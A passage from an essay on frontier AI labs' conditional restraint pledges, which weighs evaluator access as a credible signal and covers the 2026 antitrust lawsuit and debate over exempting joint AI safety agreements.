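A company's preferences show more clearly in what it gives up than in what it says. OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold before any rival promised anything, a decision it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Altman also told *Fortune* that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. These decisions, like the later cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, suggest that OpenAI thought carrying on would do it more harm than good, at least for a while. But the pause followed an accident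 of OpenAI's own, and a temporary pause doesn't show what the company would do once its safeguards were ready and its rivals had slowed down.

The promise to admit evaluators falls somewhere in between. It is a small burden for a company that means to keep an agreement and a large one for a company that means to break it. Suppose a shop owner is 40% sure that the rival would keep a restraint agreement. If owners who would keep it are three times as likely to let an auditor in as owners who would cheat, then seeing the rival admit one raises that confidence to 67%. When own harm is 5, restraint is the better choice above 50%, so the rival's decision is enough to justify it. A promise that both kinds of owner would make leaves the confidence at 40%.

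The September statements mostly show that these companies would like their rivals to slow down. Evaluators' access could show more if they can see the training runs a company would want to hide and can publish what they find. Constantin reports that Anthropic's version includes a right to publish. The clearest sign of an assurance game would be a company that didn't speed up even though it knew its rivals had slowed down and had a good chance of going unnoticed.

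### What competition law allows

Rivals who make their restraint conditional on one another's may be violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss certain safety matters.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Such an agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

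As Stan explains, their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. It cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. If courts accept this reasoning, publicly saying "I will if you will", which is how an entry clause begins, could be enough to create liability.

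Some senators tried to provide the protection the companies requested, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

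Others doubt that the companies need an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether existing principles were sufficient or the agencies should give clearer guidance. Constantin writes that European companies can't get individual exemptions because the EU abolished them in 2004. Since then, the only guidance that offers competitors some protection for joint standards has been about sustainability.

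Legal risk also weakens the case for signing. If signing exposes a shop to an expected legal cost of half a million, an owner who signs while the rival refuses is worse off than one who never signed. At own harm of 5, signing is then worthwhile only if the rival is at least 8% likely to sign too. At own harm of 2, the rival must be at least 17% likely to sign, even if both shops would keep the agreement. These thresholds are low, but a larger legal cost would raise them in proportion, and joining would become an assurance game of its own.

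Deployers can reduce the antitrust risk by choosing carefully what to restrain. If two bicycle shops agreed on a profit target of 10 million, after which both agents would leave prices alone, a court might well treat the agreement as a cartel. An agreement that banned hidden fees and false warranties, capped the agents' permissions and had an auditor read the logs would be much easier to defend. However, it would still let each owner tell the agent to earn as much as it can within those limits.
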